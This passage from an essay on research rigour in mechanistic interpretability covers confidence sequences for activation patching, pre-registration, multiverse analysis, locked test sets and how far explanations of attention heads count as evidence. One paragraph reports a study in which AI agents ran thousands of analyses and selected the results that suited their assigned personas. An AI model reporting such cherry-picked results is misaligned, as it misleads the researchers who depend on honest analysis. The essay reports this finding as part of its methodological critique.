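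Asiaee tested both versions on the name task in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 3 to 13 heads. For each circuit, Asiaee restored the heads' original activations during a run on a corrupted prompt and measured the share of lost performance this recovered. The average was between 0.959 and 0.972. With 2,000 prompts, the simple intervals were about ±0.070 and the betting intervals about ±0.005. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simple method needed 1,875. The betting method established a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 prompts, but the simple method could not do so within 2,000.

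Asiaee clipped recoveries to between 0 and 1 before averaging. This changes little for a circuit that restores nearly everything, but it would be a mistake in a screen of single heads, which needs a range that includes negative effects. If an ineffective head's recovery were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after clipping would be 0.32 instead of 0.

Confidence sequences also need a correction when a researcher screens many components. Asiaee's simplest option is the Bonferroni correction, which for 1,000 heads widens the simple interval at 2,000 prompts from 0.070 to 0.081. The interval allows for early stopping, but the estimate at its centre does not. If a study stops as soon as an effect looks large enough, that estimate will be too high on average because of the winner's curse, even with the correction.

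### Three remedies and their costs

Pre-registration means recording the analysis plan before seeing the results, preferably where others can check the date. This makes failed predictions harder to hide. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, reports the opposite of what its researchers set out to show. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publicly lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score.

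A plan's date alone doesn't guarantee that the plan was independent of the data. The record for *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) is in the researchers' own repository, and the paper acknowledges that this record establishes only the order of events. In one case, the researchers committed the decision rule a minute before the first result came in.

A registered plan can also turn out to be poor. Mahale's threshold rule discarded 78% of the combinations for one metric and 0.3% for another, but Mahale kept the rule because it was in the plan. In another registered test, the written statements differed more often than the circuits' answers did. The difference was well above the registered minimum overall, but below it at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both results, so readers can see that the registered test alone would be misleading.

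A second remedy, called multiverse analysis, is to run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results, as Mahale did. This takes more computation, and readers may struggle to interpret the results. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations and argues that the usual charts do not help readers interpret such analyses correctly. Researchers must also decide which combinations are defensible, and that decision can be biased.

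AI agents make it easier to run every combination of analysis choices and to search the results for a preferred answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas produced 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare, then selected results that suited their personas. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends publishing the agents' exact prompts and the full range of results.

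The third remedy is a locked confirmation set, which holds fresh prompts that the researcher opens only once, after settling on a single analysis. This works even if nobody recorded the earlier attempts. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what networks learn about fluids, used frozen scripts that opened each test set exactly once. In two of its three experiments, software kept the data sealed until the researchers had committed their plan.

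Each locked set supports only one confirmation, so testing another idea requires new data, which may be expensive to collect. A locked set also can't correct a misleading measure. For example, a ghost head would probably restore the greedy answer on the locked prompts too, but still have almost no effect on sampled answers.

### Whether a good explanation counts as evidence

After selecting a component, researchers usually look for an explanation of what it does. A convincing explanation makes the component more credible only if false leads seldom produce one. In terms of odds,

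odds after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | real) / P(explanation | false lead).

The shortlist of 47 heads has 25 real ones and 22 false leads. Suppose a researcher can find a convincing explanation for 80% of the real heads and 60% of the false leads. That leaves 20 real heads and about 13 false leads, so the share of real heads rises only from 53% to 61%. If a test passed 80% of the real heads but only 10% of the false leads, the share would rise to 90%.

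Nobody knows these rates for attention heads, but plausible explanations seem easy to find. Korznikov and colleagues found that automatically written descriptions fitted random features almost as well as trained ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a Pythia-160M head that earlier work had labelled "previous-token". On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

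Haklay and colleagues also had an AI agent design experiments and explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those of a system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial cues. Agreement with a published explanation is therefore weak evidence that a new experiment supports that explanation.

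High explanation scores can also mislead. These scores usually measure how well a description predicts when a component is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found structural cues in the scoring data, such as token position, that can help a scorer without using the description. The position cue appeared again in 500 more GPT-2 features but not in Gemma, and the study did not show that such cues changed which explanations ranked highest.

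An explanation adds even less if it repeats the reason for choosing the component. Researchers who select heads because their attention patterns fit a task will find that the patterns make sense. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads this way and then ablated them, for four tasks in three models of about a billion parameters or more. The procedure worked across models, but the specific circuit it identified did not carry over.

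Noël's project shows that replication within the same data isn't enough to confirm an effect, even one with a plausible explanation. Several effects found with 96 text sequences were statistically significant, recurred across subsets and had a mechanism to explain them, but none held up with 384 sequences.

An explanation becomes useful evidence when it leads to a new prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks a head copies the name of the person who receives a gift, but that person is also the first one mentioned in every screening prompt. The head might instead copy the first name. The researcher can write prompts that mention the recipient second and predict, before running them, that patching the head will still affect the recipient's name. If patching affects the first name instead, the original explanation is wrong, even though it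 fitted every screening prompt.

Explanations also imply predictions about groups of components. If two heads supposedly do the same job, exchanging them should change the output less than exchanging heads with different jobs. Haklay and colleagues propose a test of this kind, based on whether components are interchangeable, that doesn't need a published explanation to compare against. The researcher has to fix the groups before measuring the exchanges, because heads grouped by the results would pass automatically.
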